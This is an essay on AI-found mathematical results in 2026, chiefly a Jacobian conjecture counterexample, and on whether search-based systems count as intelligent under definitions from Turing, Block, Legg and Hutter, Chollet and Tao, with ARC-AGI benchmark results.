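The most discussed AI discovery of summer 2026 concerns the Jacobian conjecture and fits on a few lines. A polynomial map takes a point (x, y, z) to another point whose coordinates are polynomials in x, y and z. Its Jacobian determinant measures how the map stretches volume near each point, and the map is reversible near any point where the determinant is not zero. The conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed as a question in 1939, is that a polynomial map whose determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere has a polynomial inverse. Other functions can be reversible near every point and still send different points to the same place, as the complex exponential function does when it equals 1 at both 0 and 2πi. The conjecture implies that polynomial maps cannot do this.

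On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample that he had found with the company's model Claude Fable 5. The map F sends (x, y, z) to the point with coordinates

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy),

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy),

2x − 3x²y − x³z.

At (0, 0, −1/4), every term containing x or y vanishes, which leaves (−1/4, 0, 0). At (1, −3/2, 13/2), xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2. The three coordinates are then

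(−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(1/4) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4,

−3/2 + 3(1/4)(13/2) + 3(9/4)(−1/2) = −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0,

2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

F sends both points to (−1/4, 0, 0), and it sends (−1, 3/2, 13/2) there too. No function can send one point back to three places, so F has no inverse. The determinant takes longer to work out by hand, but it is −2 everywhere. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed all of this with the proof checker Isabelle. The conjecture is therefore false in three or more dimensions, though the two-dimensional case remains open.

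### Why trying coefficients was unlikely to work

*A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (Tao, 2026) gives a simple argument that brute force would probably not have found this map. The map's coordinates are polynomials of degree at most seven, so its Jacobian determinant could have degree as high as 3 × 6 = 18. A polynomial of degree 18 in three variables has 21 × 20 × 19 / 6 = 1,330 coefficients, and all but the constant one must be zero, which gives 1,329 conditions. (The first version of the post on Tao's blog, What's new, gave 1,299.) Each coordinate has at most 120 coefficients to adjust.

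Each of the map's three coordinates has 120 coefficients, so the whole map has 360, which is still far fewer than 1,329. The coefficients of Alpöge's map lie between −12 and 12. If each coefficient could be any whole number in that range, there would be about 10⁵⁰³ maps to try.

But having more conditions than unknowns does not rule out easy solutions. The map that sends (x, y, z) to (x, y + x⁷, z) also has degree seven and meets all 1,329 conditions, because its determinant is 1. It has an obvious inverse, so it isn't a counterexample, but it shows that all the conditions can hold for a simple reason. Tao's count implies that someone choosing coefficients independently would be very unlikely to find the counterexample, but it doesn't measure how hard the counterexample is to find by searching only maps with a suitable structure.

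### Three ways to factor a cubic

Tao's post then explains where such a structure could come from. Multiplying a linear polynomial L by a quadratic polynomial Q gives a cubic. A typical cubic is the product of three linear factors, and any of them can be L, with the product of the other two as Q, so three pairs (L, Q) give the same cubic.

Doubling L and halving Q leaves the product unchanged, so the pairs also need a fixed scale. Tao fixes it by setting a quantity called the resultant to 1. The resultant is zero exactly when L and Q share a root, so this condition also ensures that they do not share one. If the cubic then changes slightly, its roots move only slightly, and one can still tell which of them belongs to L. Multiplication is therefore reversible near every pair, although it is three-to-one overall.

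The pairs form a four-dimensional space. Tao reduces it to three dimensions by fixing one coefficient of the cubic at 1, but the result is a curved set inside a five-dimensional space, and the conjecture concerns ordinary three-dimensional space. A polynomial change of variables turns the curved set into ordinary space, which Tao calls a miracle and for which he had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation. In the new variables, multiplying L by Q becomes Alpöge's map, apart from some rescaling.

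The three points above correspond to the cubic

s²t − t³/4 = t(s − t/2)(s + t/2).

Choosing t as L gives the point (0, 0, −1/4), choosing s − t/2 gives (1, −3/2, 13/2), and choosing s + t/2 with its sign reversed gives (−1, 3/2, 13/2).

*Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) develops another picture, found by the mathematician David Speyer. Two tangent lines to a parabola pass through any point outside it. For a certain cubic curve there are usually three, so if a map sends each choice of a place on the curve and a position along the tangent there to the corresponding point in the plane, it is typically three-to-one. This map fails the Jacobian condition on the curve itself, where tangents merge, but further changes of variables cancel the failure by sending the points that would have merged off to infinity. Gao also describes how, a day after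 the announcement, Gallagher produced a typically d-to-one counterexample for each whole number d from three upwards.

A third derivation shows how small the search could have been. In *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, van den Essen (2026) takes x + x²y + x³z as the third coordinate. This polynomial can be factored, and no coordinate of an invertible polynomial map can be, so any map that uses it and meets the Jacobian condition is a counterexample. He then makes the simplest choice available at each step, such as letting z appear only to the first power in the other two coordinates. This leaves six unknown numbers, and solving a few equations gives −2/3, −2/3, −2/9, 1, −2/3 and −2/9.

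Someone who could not solve the equations could still find these numbers by brute force. There are 19 multiples of 1/9 from −1 to 1, so six unknowns allow 19⁶ combinations, or about 47 million. A computer testing 10,000 a second would finish in under 80 minutes. We know to try ninths and this form of the map only in hindsight, because van den Essen started from a feature of Alpöge's example. But comparing 10⁵⁰³ with 47 million suggests that most of the difficulty lay in finding the right form, as with the mutilated chessboard.

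### What people know about how the model found it

None of these explanations shows how Claude Fable 5 arrived at the map, and the process is still unknown. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* reported that the details of Alpöge's prompts and the model's output were not public. *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that Alpöge credited the mathematician Akhil Mathew with suggesting the problem but did not reply to a request for comment. In September van den Essen, who had worked on the conjecture since 1985, wrote that it was not at all clear how Alpöge had found the example.

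Others, including Schneier, have used the result to infer how the AI found it. Monash Lens described the difficulty as finding a good way through an enormous space of maps. The essay *Brute intelligence* describes such work as educated trial and error on an industrial scale. It quotes the mathematician Andrew Blumberg, who was not surprised that AI had found a short counterexample that people had missed because searching for it was "a pain". These accounts are plausible, but a model could have produced the same map after very few trials by starting from the idea of multiplying polynomials and working out the consequences.

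*How to Get a Fable CoT for the Jacobian Conjecture Refutation* describes how a programmer who posts as SonOfLilit tried to reconstruct the reasoning behind the refutation. He showed one copy of Claude Fable the map and had it write hints for a second copy, then added or removed hints depending on how the second copy did. With enough hints, the second copy found a counterexample. The hints included looking in three dimensions, looking for a three-to-one map, and combining two maps whose determinants nearly cancel. They contain so much of the discovery that we can learn little from the experiment about how the model managed without them.

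Some other discoveries are better documented publicly. Dmitry Rybin, a mathematician and startup founder, used ChatGPT to disprove a different conjecture and posted the conversation. According to *Brute intelligence*, he began with "You should do a breakthrough" and sent only three more messages, each telling the model to keep going until it had a complete counterexample. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol received similar encouragement before it proved the cycle double cover conjecture. In these cases people contributed persistence and a standard for when to stop, so the mathematical guidance had to come from the model.

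Scientific American reports that a team at Anthropic had earlier told Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about where the Riemann zeta function equals zero. Claude soon abandoned the hypothesis and found a new result on a related question. According to Anthropic, other copies of the model then reviewed the proofs, looked for counterexamples, searched 54 papers for earlier versions of the result and proved it again from scratch. The system therefore did much of its own evaluating and also found a question worth answering, though one close to the question its users had asked.

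### What the scale of the effort can show

One result from autumn 2026 concerns the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. OpenAI's published proof shows that they can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours. If every agent ran throughout, that adds up to 880,000 hours, or about 100 years.

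We can't tell from the amount of work, a century in total, whether the agents relied on brute force. They could have tried thousands of unrelated approaches, or most of them could have filled in the details of one good idea that came early. There are so many possible proofs that 880,000 hours of random enumeration would not have helped. The origin of the approach matters more, and it is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI adopted the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. Even a brief hint that a particular method works could have saved the agents a great deal of searching.

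In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so the model solved or made progress on about 9% of them. This rate is more informative than most announcements because it counts the failures. However, it includes problems that were only partly solved, and a single prompt can start a very long search. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error.

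In November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude, that ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Five days later a version of 76,000 lines was available, less than 1/200 of the length. The length of a proof is therefore a poor measure of how difficult it was to discover. It also leaves out the attempts that failed, and a short proof can take much longer to find than a long one. Alpöge says he guided the approach until Claude outpaced him near the end, so the search also drew on a mathematician's judgment about which direction to take.

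Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, complains that AI companies announce their successes but not their failures, and often do not disclose how many attempts, how much computing power or how much human help a result took. Readers who do not know the number of attempts cannot tell a proof that a model finds half the time from one it finds once in 10,000 tries. He points to First Proof for better evidence. In this project, mathematicians contribute research problems they have solved but never posted online. In its second round, experts marked the answers of four AI systems to ten such problems. For seven of the ten, at least one system gave an answer that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revision. The computing cost tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

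No system could have copied those solutions from the internet, and a few hundred dollars buys far too little computing to find a research proof by trying steps at random. So the systems must have had a good way of choosing what to try. The results don't show how many approaches each system tried before it settled on one.

### How AI proofs of Euclid differ from the usual ones

Finished proofs can at least show whether a model follows regular patterns. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had three models prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*, allowing each proof to use only the definitions, the basic assumptions and earlier propositions. They then compared the results each proof cited with those cited in Thomas Heath's English translation.

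They measured the overlap as the number of results that both proofs cite divided by the number that at least one of them cites. If one proof cites five results and another cites seven, and they share four, the overlap is 4/8 = 0.5. The overlap averaged about 0.68 between separate runs of Claude Opus 4.6, but only about 0.37 between those runs and Heath's text. Results for Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra followed the same pattern.

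The models tended to build arguments from definitions and basic assumptions. These made up about 40% of Opus's citations, compared with 13% in Heath. The *Elements* proves proposition 18 of Book V, which concerns ratios, by contradiction from three earlier propositions. The AI proof worked from the definition of proportion and shared no citations with the proof in the *Elements*. Telling GPT-6 Astra to prefer established propositions made almost no difference.

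Part of the gap probably arises because Euclid leaves many obvious steps unstated, while the models were told to list everything they used. About 68% of Opus's proofs followed the same argument as Heath's and differed only in how much detail they cited, while about 27% took a different route. Li and colleagues also compared the models with only one human text, and two human geometers might differ from each other just as much.

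The consistency between runs is good evidence against random enumeration, which would be unlikely to choose the same steps twice. It is weaker evidence against search, because a model could try many arguments and end up with the same one each time if its evaluator always scores that one highest. The *Elements* is among the most widely reprinted books in history, so its proofs were surely in the models' training data, and proving these propositions again need not resemble discovering something new.

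### Whether a proof has to be understood

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that a proof must give people understanding. On that view, 17 million lines that only a computer can read may establish that a theorem is true without giving mathematicians what they want from a proof. Tao takes a similar position. He says that after mathematicians find and check a proof, they explain it, absorb it into their own work and eventually put it in textbooks. He finds that AI-written proofs often dwell on trivial steps and pass quickly over the interesting ones.

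The Jacobian counterexample shows that people can check even a very short argument without understanding why its result is true. Anyone who knows some algebra can confirm that F sends three points to the same point, but the calculation does not show why such a map exists. Mathew told Roytburg that one can check it is correct, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story". Tao, Speyer and others provided such an explanation within four days.

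A defender of AI mathematics can reply that understanding often comes later for human discoveries too. Galois's referees could not follow his work, but it was already mathematics before anyone explained it. That seems right about discovery, though De Toffoli and Duede could agree and still insist that the work is unfinished until people understand it. Their requirement is about a proof's readers, so we can't use it to judge whether the search that produced the proof was blind or well guided, or whether the system that ran the search understood anything.

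Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, told Roytburg that understanding something means making it "fit in your brain", so that you could regenerate the result from the idea. He also said in July that AI could not yet produce a delicate 150-page proof. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came out in September and is 166 pages long. Buzzard's test of understanding has held up better than his prediction. To apply it to a model, one could remove the finished proof and see whether the model can rebuild the argument from a one-line summary. The model should also be able to identify which steps would fail if the theorem's assumptions changed.

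Tao would like authors to describe their false starts, because other mathematicians learn from them. An AI system's record of false starts would also show how many candidates it had formed and rejected, but companies that sell these systems usually keep their models' full reasoning private.

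## What counts as intelligence in a machine

Even a complete record of an AI system's false starts would not settle whether the system is intelligent. On reading that a model had tried 900 approaches before one worked, one mathematician might conclude that it had only been searching, while another might object that mathematicians work the same way.

### Dismissing the machine because it searches

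The dismissive argument is short:

1. The machine only searches.
2. Search is not intelligence.
3. Therefore the machine is not intelligent.

The claim that the machine only searches is wrong whether searching means random enumeration or guided search. Random enumeration could not have found the proofs of 2026 within the lifetime of the universe. Guided search needs something to guide it, and in a trained system that is usually a network, such as AlphaGo's policy network, that need not do any searching itself.

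The claim that search is not intelligence is also ambiguous. It could mean that nothing that works by searching is intelligent, but a physician who rules out one diagnosis after another is searching intelligently. Or it could mean that search is not enough for intelligence. That is surely true, since Dawkins's program for breeding a line of *Hamlet* searches and nobody would call it intelligent. But it follows that a machine is not intelligent only if the machine has nothing except search, and a trained system also has what it learned.

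A better version of the dismissal comes from chess. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could examine about 200 million positions a second. A person can examine very few, and so has to understand chess to play it well. Good play is therefore evidence of intelligence in a person, but much weaker evidence in a machine without this limitation. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) quotes Buckmaster's reaction to OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, "This is a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment." The comparison fits the shock of the announcement better than the method behind the proof, since speed alone could not have found so long a proof.

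Turing remarked in 1948 that people are less inclined to see intelligence in something once they can explain and predict its behaviour. He was right that people react this way, but behaviour can still be intelligent after it has been explained, just as it can still be creative.

### The argument from parity

The opposite argument starts from human beings:

1. Human creative thought consists of generating ideas and selecting among them.
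2. Human creative thought is intelligent.
3. Processes that are alike deserve the same name.
4. The machine also generates ideas and selects among them.
5. Therefore the machine is intelligent.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested in *Terence Tao*, his March 2026 interview with Tao, that the astronomer Johannes Kepler resembled a language model at a high temperature. Kepler first believed that the five Platonic solids, such as the cube and the tetrahedron, fitted exactly between the orbits of the six known planets. Tycho Brahe's observations showed that this was wrong by about 10%. Kepler tried other relationships for years, some of them musical, and eventually found that the square of a planet's year is proportional to the cube of its distance from the Sun. Mars is 1.524 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is and takes 1.881 years to orbit it, and 1.524³ and 1.881² are both about 3.54.

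Tao agreed that Kepler must have tried many ideas that failed. But he thought Brahe should be celebrated too, because Brahe's data were ten times as precise as any before and let Kepler tell which ideas were wrong.

Some human creative thought consists of generating options and selecting among them. Not all of it has to, since an expert who recognises the right move at once has not rejected any alternatives.

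The parity argument's weakest premise is that similar processes deserve the same name. Natural selection and Dawkins's program both produce variants and keep some of them, but hardly anyone would call either intelligent. Besides producing and selecting variants, Kepler knew Euclid's geometry, could recognise a 10% error as a failure, and was deliberately looking for a law. A machine that shares these features has a better claim to intelligence than one that only produces and selects variants. But deciding which features matter already means defining intelligence, which the parity argument was supposed to make unnecessary. The argument works only against people who dismiss a machine solely because it searches.

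### Concluding that people are less intelligent

Someone could also accept that human creative thought is search and that search is not intelligence, and conclude that human creative thought is not intelligent. The argument is valid, and some people find its conclusion refreshingly humble.

In 1928 the physicist Arthur Eddington argued in much the same way that his desk was not really solid, because physics had shown that it was mostly empty space. The philosopher Susan Stebbing replied that people learn the word "solid" from things like desks. Physicists had discovered what solidity consists of, and the desk was as solid as before. Similarly, people learn the word "intelligent" from cases like Kepler's. If Kepler turns out to have searched, we will have learned something about how intelligence can work.

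It seems right to conclude, more modestly, that a single success often shows less intelligence than it appears to. Tao pointed out that Kepler had only six planets to fit his law to, and was lucky that they led him to the right one. The astronomer Johann Bode later reasoned much as Kepler did, from the same kind of evidence, when he promoted a rule for the planets' distances from the Sun, but his pattern was a coincidence. The rule fitted Uranus when it was discovered, and then Ceres, which turned up in the gap the rule had left between Mars and Jupiter. But it puts Neptune, which was discovered later, at 38.8 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, and the true figure is 30.1.

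The same caution applies to machines. Tao told Patel that AI tools solved only 1% or 2% of open problems in systematic tests, although the announced successes made them look far better. The rate was about 9%, counting partial solutions, on the problems behind OpenAI's October manuscripts.

### Judging by conversation

Turing avoided defining intelligence in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He proposed a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of getting it right after five minutes.

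Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran Turing tests for *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was told to play a particular kind of young person, and 36% of the time without those instructions. The instructions can hardly have made the model more intelligent, so the test partly measures acting ability.

In the sample dialogue Turing wrote for his test, the judge asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The respondent waits about 30 seconds and answers 105,621, which is wrong by 100. An instant, correct answer would have shown that the respondent was a machine. Turing accepted that a machine might think very differently from a person and fail the test for that reason. He considered passing good evidence that a machine was thinking, but drew no conclusion about a machine that failed.

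By this standard it doesn't matter whether the machine searches. If it converses well enough, how it chose its words is irrelevant.

### The machine that looks up every reply

The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that whether a machine is intelligent depends on how it produces its replies. He imagined programmers who write down every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour and store them in a machine. When the judge in a Turing test types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins that way and prints the next line. The machine could pass the test, but Block thought it would have the intelligence of a toaster, because the programmers had done all the thinking. He did not require an intelligent machine to work the way a human mind does.

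The table would be enormous, because it needs a reply for everything the judge might have typed so far. In five minutes a judge might type 60 words, or about 300 characters. With 26 letters and a space, that makes 27³⁰⁰ possible strings, or about 10⁴²⁹, though nearly all are gibberish. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951 that English carries roughly one bit of information per character. At that rate, the number of plausible texts about doubles with each character, so the judge's side of the conversation could go in about 2³⁰⁰, or 2 × 10⁹⁰, plausible ways.

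The physicist Seth Lloyd estimated in 2002 that all the matter and radiation in the observable universe could store about 10⁹⁰ bits. Even if each reply took up only one bit, the table for a five-minute chat would not fit. In Block's hour-long conversation, the judge might type 3,600 characters, and the table would need about 10¹⁰⁸⁴ entries.

Stuart Shieber, in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), and Aaronson, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), defended the test by pointing to how fast a table of replies grows. The table roughly doubles in size with every character the judge types, while a real machine's storage is fixed and much smaller. A language model with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each contains 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. If it were a table with one-bit entries, it would run out after about 44 characters, which is less than one line of typing.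 If it can still reply sensibly after several minutes, to a judge who can raise any subject, it must be computing its replies from something far more compact than a list. Similarly, a child who can multiply any two 20-digit numbers must know a method, because nobody could memorise 10⁴⁰ products.

Block can answer that he was discussing what intelligence is, and that a machine too big to build is still a counterexample to a definition. That seems correct, and it is consistent with Shieber's argument, which shows that we can rule out a lookup table when we judge any machine that could exist.

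A compact machine is not necessarily intelligent. A short program with unlimited time might search for each reply by brute force, so the argument needs a limit on time as well as on storage. A compact program can also rely on simple tricks. ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that turns people's statements back into questions, fooled Jones and Bergen's judges 23% of the time. Judges need to ask longer and harder questions to rule out such tricks.

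### Achieving goals in many environments

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter surveyed dozens of definitions of intelligence and tried to capture what they had in common. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they define it as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and give a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, such as a game, a maze or a stock market. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment. The sum covers every environment a computer could simulate and gives simpler ones more weight. An environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer than another's has 1/1,024 of the weight.

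A specialized program scores badly by this measure. A chess program earns rewards in one environment and does no better than chance in nearly all the others, so its total is small.

The formula leaves out how much computing the agent does, so exhaustive search scores extremely well. With unlimited computing power, an agent could list every program up to some length, discard those that conflict with what it has observed, and treat the rest as possible descriptions of its environment, giving more weight to the shorter ones. It could then work out the consequences of every sequence of actions under each description and choose the action with the highest expected reward. Hutter had already described an ideal agent of this kind, AIXI, which gets the highest possible score. No computer could run it, because it considers programs of every length.

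Limiting the length of the programs makes the procedure possible in principle, but still far too slow to be practical. A hundred bits hold about as much information as a dozen typed characters, and there are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ programs of up to that length. A computer that ran a billion of them every second would need 80 trillion years to run them all.

By this definition, the dismissive argument fails, because the most intelligent agent possible searches exhaustively. Legg and Hutter deliberately left efficiency out, which has some merit. If two people always play the same chess moves and there is no clock, it would be odd to say that the slower one is worse at chess. But real environments have time limits, and an agent that needs trillions of years to choose a move will earn few rewards in them.

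The scores also depend on the programming language used to measure K. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a sufficiently contrived language can make AIXI behave very badly. A defender can require the programming language to be a natural choice, but nobody has defined precisely what makes a choice natural.

### Learning efficiently

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, wanted a definition of intelligence that no one could satisfy by brute force. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce it by giving a system enough built-in knowledge or training data. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Roughly, a system scores higher when its new tasks differ more from what it has met before and when it needs less knowledge and experience to learn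 them. If two students start with the same knowledge and reach the same level of Spanish, one after 100 hours and the other after 1,000, the faster one is more intelligent by this standard. Chollet said in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *François Chollet* that an early influence was the psychologist Jean Piaget, who held that children construct their intelligence in stages.

Chollet also published a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, usually about three, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. There are ten colours, so a 10 × 10 answer has 10¹⁰⁰ possibilities, and random colouring has almost no chance of producing the right one.

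Searching for the rule is much easier, because the example pairs act as an evaluator. Any program that turns the first grid in each pair into the second is a candidate. Johan Sokrates Wind won the first public competition in 2020 with a program that combined 142 hand-written transformations, such as rotating a grid or cropping it to one object. There are about 400 million ways to chain four of these together, few enough for a computer to search a good part of them. His program solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles, and all the entries together solved 49%, so brute force could solve much of a test designed to resist it.

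Language models were better at generating candidates for the same kind of search. In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt used one to write and refine thousands of candidate programs for each puzzle. According to a copy of a public leaderboard in *OpenClaw leads official ARC-AGI-3 community leaderboard*, his method scored 43% and cost $40,000. In December Jeremy Berman's evolutionary search over such programs reached 53.6% for $2,900. OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% that month with six attempts per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024, a gain of about 12 percentage points from about 170 times as many attempts.

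ARC-AGI-2, which followed in 2025, has puzzles chosen to be harder to solve by brute force. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives that year's winning score as 24%, at $0.20 per puzzle. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the following year with 91.25% and that three other teams also passed 85%.

ARC Prize, which runs the competition, says in its *Leaderboard* that true intelligence means solving problems "efficiently with minimal resources", so it publishes costs next to scores. But a program can be cheap to run without learning efficiently. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program that has no neural network and uses evolutionary search to find the rules. It scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 each, more than 5,000 times cheaper than the 2025 winner. That cost is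 remarkably low for its score, but under Chollet's definition, the knowledge of objects and patterns that its designers built in counts against it.

### The newest ARC results

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small games without instructions. The player must work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. People can solve all the games. Two leading models scored below 1% in the spring, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. GPT-5.6 reached 7.8% in July, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

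Part of the problem was memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 scored about three times as high when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense it as the game went on. With these settings, GPT-5.6 finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level under the official conditions.

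ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a much larger jump in September. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games, at a cost of about $26,000. With a harness that preserved the model's reasoning between moves, it scored 99.9% for about $19,000. Faisal reports that in December its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% with the standard harness and 100% with the other. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score with the standard harness, 81.2%.

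Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the harness with Astra's near-perfect result. A common harness is certainly fairer for comparing companies, but the standard one lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. A person who had to forget everything except their notes after each move would probably do worse too, and nobody would then credit their usual performance to their memory instead of to them.

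GPT-6 Astra's costs are good evidence against brute force. A system that improves by making more tries should cost more as its score rises, as o3 did. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% for about $48,000 at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% for $26,000 at maximum effort, because it needed fewer actions when it reasoned more. ARC Prize also reports that the model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels, and that it described the games to itself in compact logical rules.

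If only experience within the game counts, GPT-6 Astra learned these games more efficiently than most people. But Chollet's definition also counts what the learner brought to the game. A person has spent a childhood handling objects and perhaps years playing video games, while the model was trained on more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes. Nobody knows how to measure these on one scale, so the definition gives no agreed answer about which is more intelligent. ARC Prize plans a fourth test for early 2027, which Faisal says will require genuinely new ideas.

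### Tao on cleverness and intelligence

In December 2025 Tao wrote that he doubted current tools could lead to genuine artificial general intelligence. He thought they were achieving something weaker, "artificial general cleverness", which he defined as the ability to solve broad classes of complex problems by somewhat ad hoc means. Those means may depend on chance or brute force, and they may be ungrounded, fallible, impossible to interpret, or traceable to similar tricks in the training data. With strict checking, the results can still be very useful. Tao compared the disappointment people feel with these tools to the disappointment of learning how a magician did a trick. He added that cleverness and intelligence tend to go together in people but are much less closely linked in AI.

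The post explains cleverness better than intelligence, so Patel asked Tao for an example of intelligence that goes beyond cleverness. Tao described two mathematicians working on a problem that neither knows how to solve. One suggests a strategy, they test it, it fails, and they modify it. They gradually learn what works and what doesn't until they see how to solve the problem. He compared AI tools to robots that can jump higher than any person but cannot grab a handhold, stay there, pull others up and jump again. The tools also don't retain what they have done when a new session starts.

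Tao has praised AI tools more warmly since his December post. In March he called current models "ready for primetime", according to Nicholson's *AI Is Ready for Primetime in Math and Theoretical Physics* (2026), published on OpenAI's site. In September he published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), a declaration in which 25 Fields medallists, including Tao, grant that language models can solve major outstanding problems in many fields. This is consistent with the December post, where he already allowed that cleverness could achieve a great deal. At the mathematicians' congress in July, he complained that people had found a way to "automate outcomes without process" (Simons Foundation, *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math*, 2026).

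One of Tao's remarks to Patel is in some tension with the post. He said that people were going through a cognitive version of the Copernican revolution and discovering "very different types of intelligence" with different strengths. If AI tools are among them, then what he had called cleverness is a kind of intelligence.

### Whether human thought would pass

Human thought has every feature that Tao lists under cleverness. Kepler tried one relationship after another. People make mistakes even when working out the price of a bat and a ball. The nurses who detected infections early could not at first explain how. Mathematicians also reuse old tricks, according to Tao, who told Patel that they start on a new problem by trying the standard methods one by one, and that papers in the top journals usually rely on existing methods for about 80% of the solution.

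These features therefore cannot show that a thinker lacks intelligence. Tao could reply that people also build on partial progress. That is a better criterion, and most good mathematicians would meet it, but some people would sometimes fail to. For example, the student who filled 61 pages with failed attempts at the mutilated chessboard kept placing dominoes despite having a record of partial results.

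AI systems have also come closer to meeting it since March. GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra did far better at ARC's games when they could keep their earlier reasoning, which suggests they were building on it. They still do not usually carry what they learn into a new session unless someone saves it for them. But requiring lasting memory for intelligence seems too strict. Henry Molaison, who lost the ability to form lasting new memories after brain surgery in 1953, later scored above average on IQ tests.

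### Four systems compared

The definitions give different verdicts even on simple cases.

| Standard | Random enumerator | Lookup table | Guided searcher that learns from failure | Person who has a sudden insight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing: converses like a person | Fails | Passes, if it could exist | Passes only if it can converse | Passes |
| Block: has the right kind of inner process | Fails | Fails | May pass | Passes |
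| Legg and Hutter: achieves goals in many environments | Very low | As high as the agent it copies | High only if it is versatile | High |
| Chollet: learns new skills efficiently | None | None | High only if it needs few failures | High, if the insight took little practice |
| Tao: builds on partial progress | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes if the insight grew out of earlier work |

A random enumerator does badly by every definition of intelligence, so rejecting it doesn't require choosing one. Tao's standard of cleverness is easier to meet, since even random enumeration would solve a broad class of problems by brute force if it had a reliable checker and unlimited computing power.

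The definitions disagree most about a lookup table. Legg and Hutter's formula depends only on what an agent does, so a table that listed an excellent agent's action after every possible history would earn the same score as that agent until its entries ran out. By Chollet's definition, the table has skill but no intelligence, because it can never learn anything its builders left out.

Among the machines, a guided searcher that learns from failure seems the strongest candidate for intelligence. ARC Prize's (2025) statement that "refinement is intelligence", made about systems that repeatedly improve their own answers, is too simple, because Dawkins's program also refines its answers. AlphaGo Zero learned from failure and became superhuman at Go, but it learned nothing else, so it fails Turing's test and scores very low for breadth. It also scores very low for efficient learning, because it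 played 4.9 million games against itself in its first three days of training. A professional playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play that many.

The person with the insight is harder to place than the table suggests, because most of these definitions describe general ability, and an insight is a single event. Wagner Dodge's escape fire is impressive by Chollet's standard because he had one attempt, no practice and very little time. Poincaré's idea on the omnibus followed fifteen days of work on the same functions, so it fits Tao's description of cumulative progress better than its suddenness suggests. The people who solved Maier's two-string puzzle after he set a string swinging owed their insight partly to a hint they had not noticed. Their solution is therefore weaker evidence of intelligence, though they still had to see how a swinging string could help.
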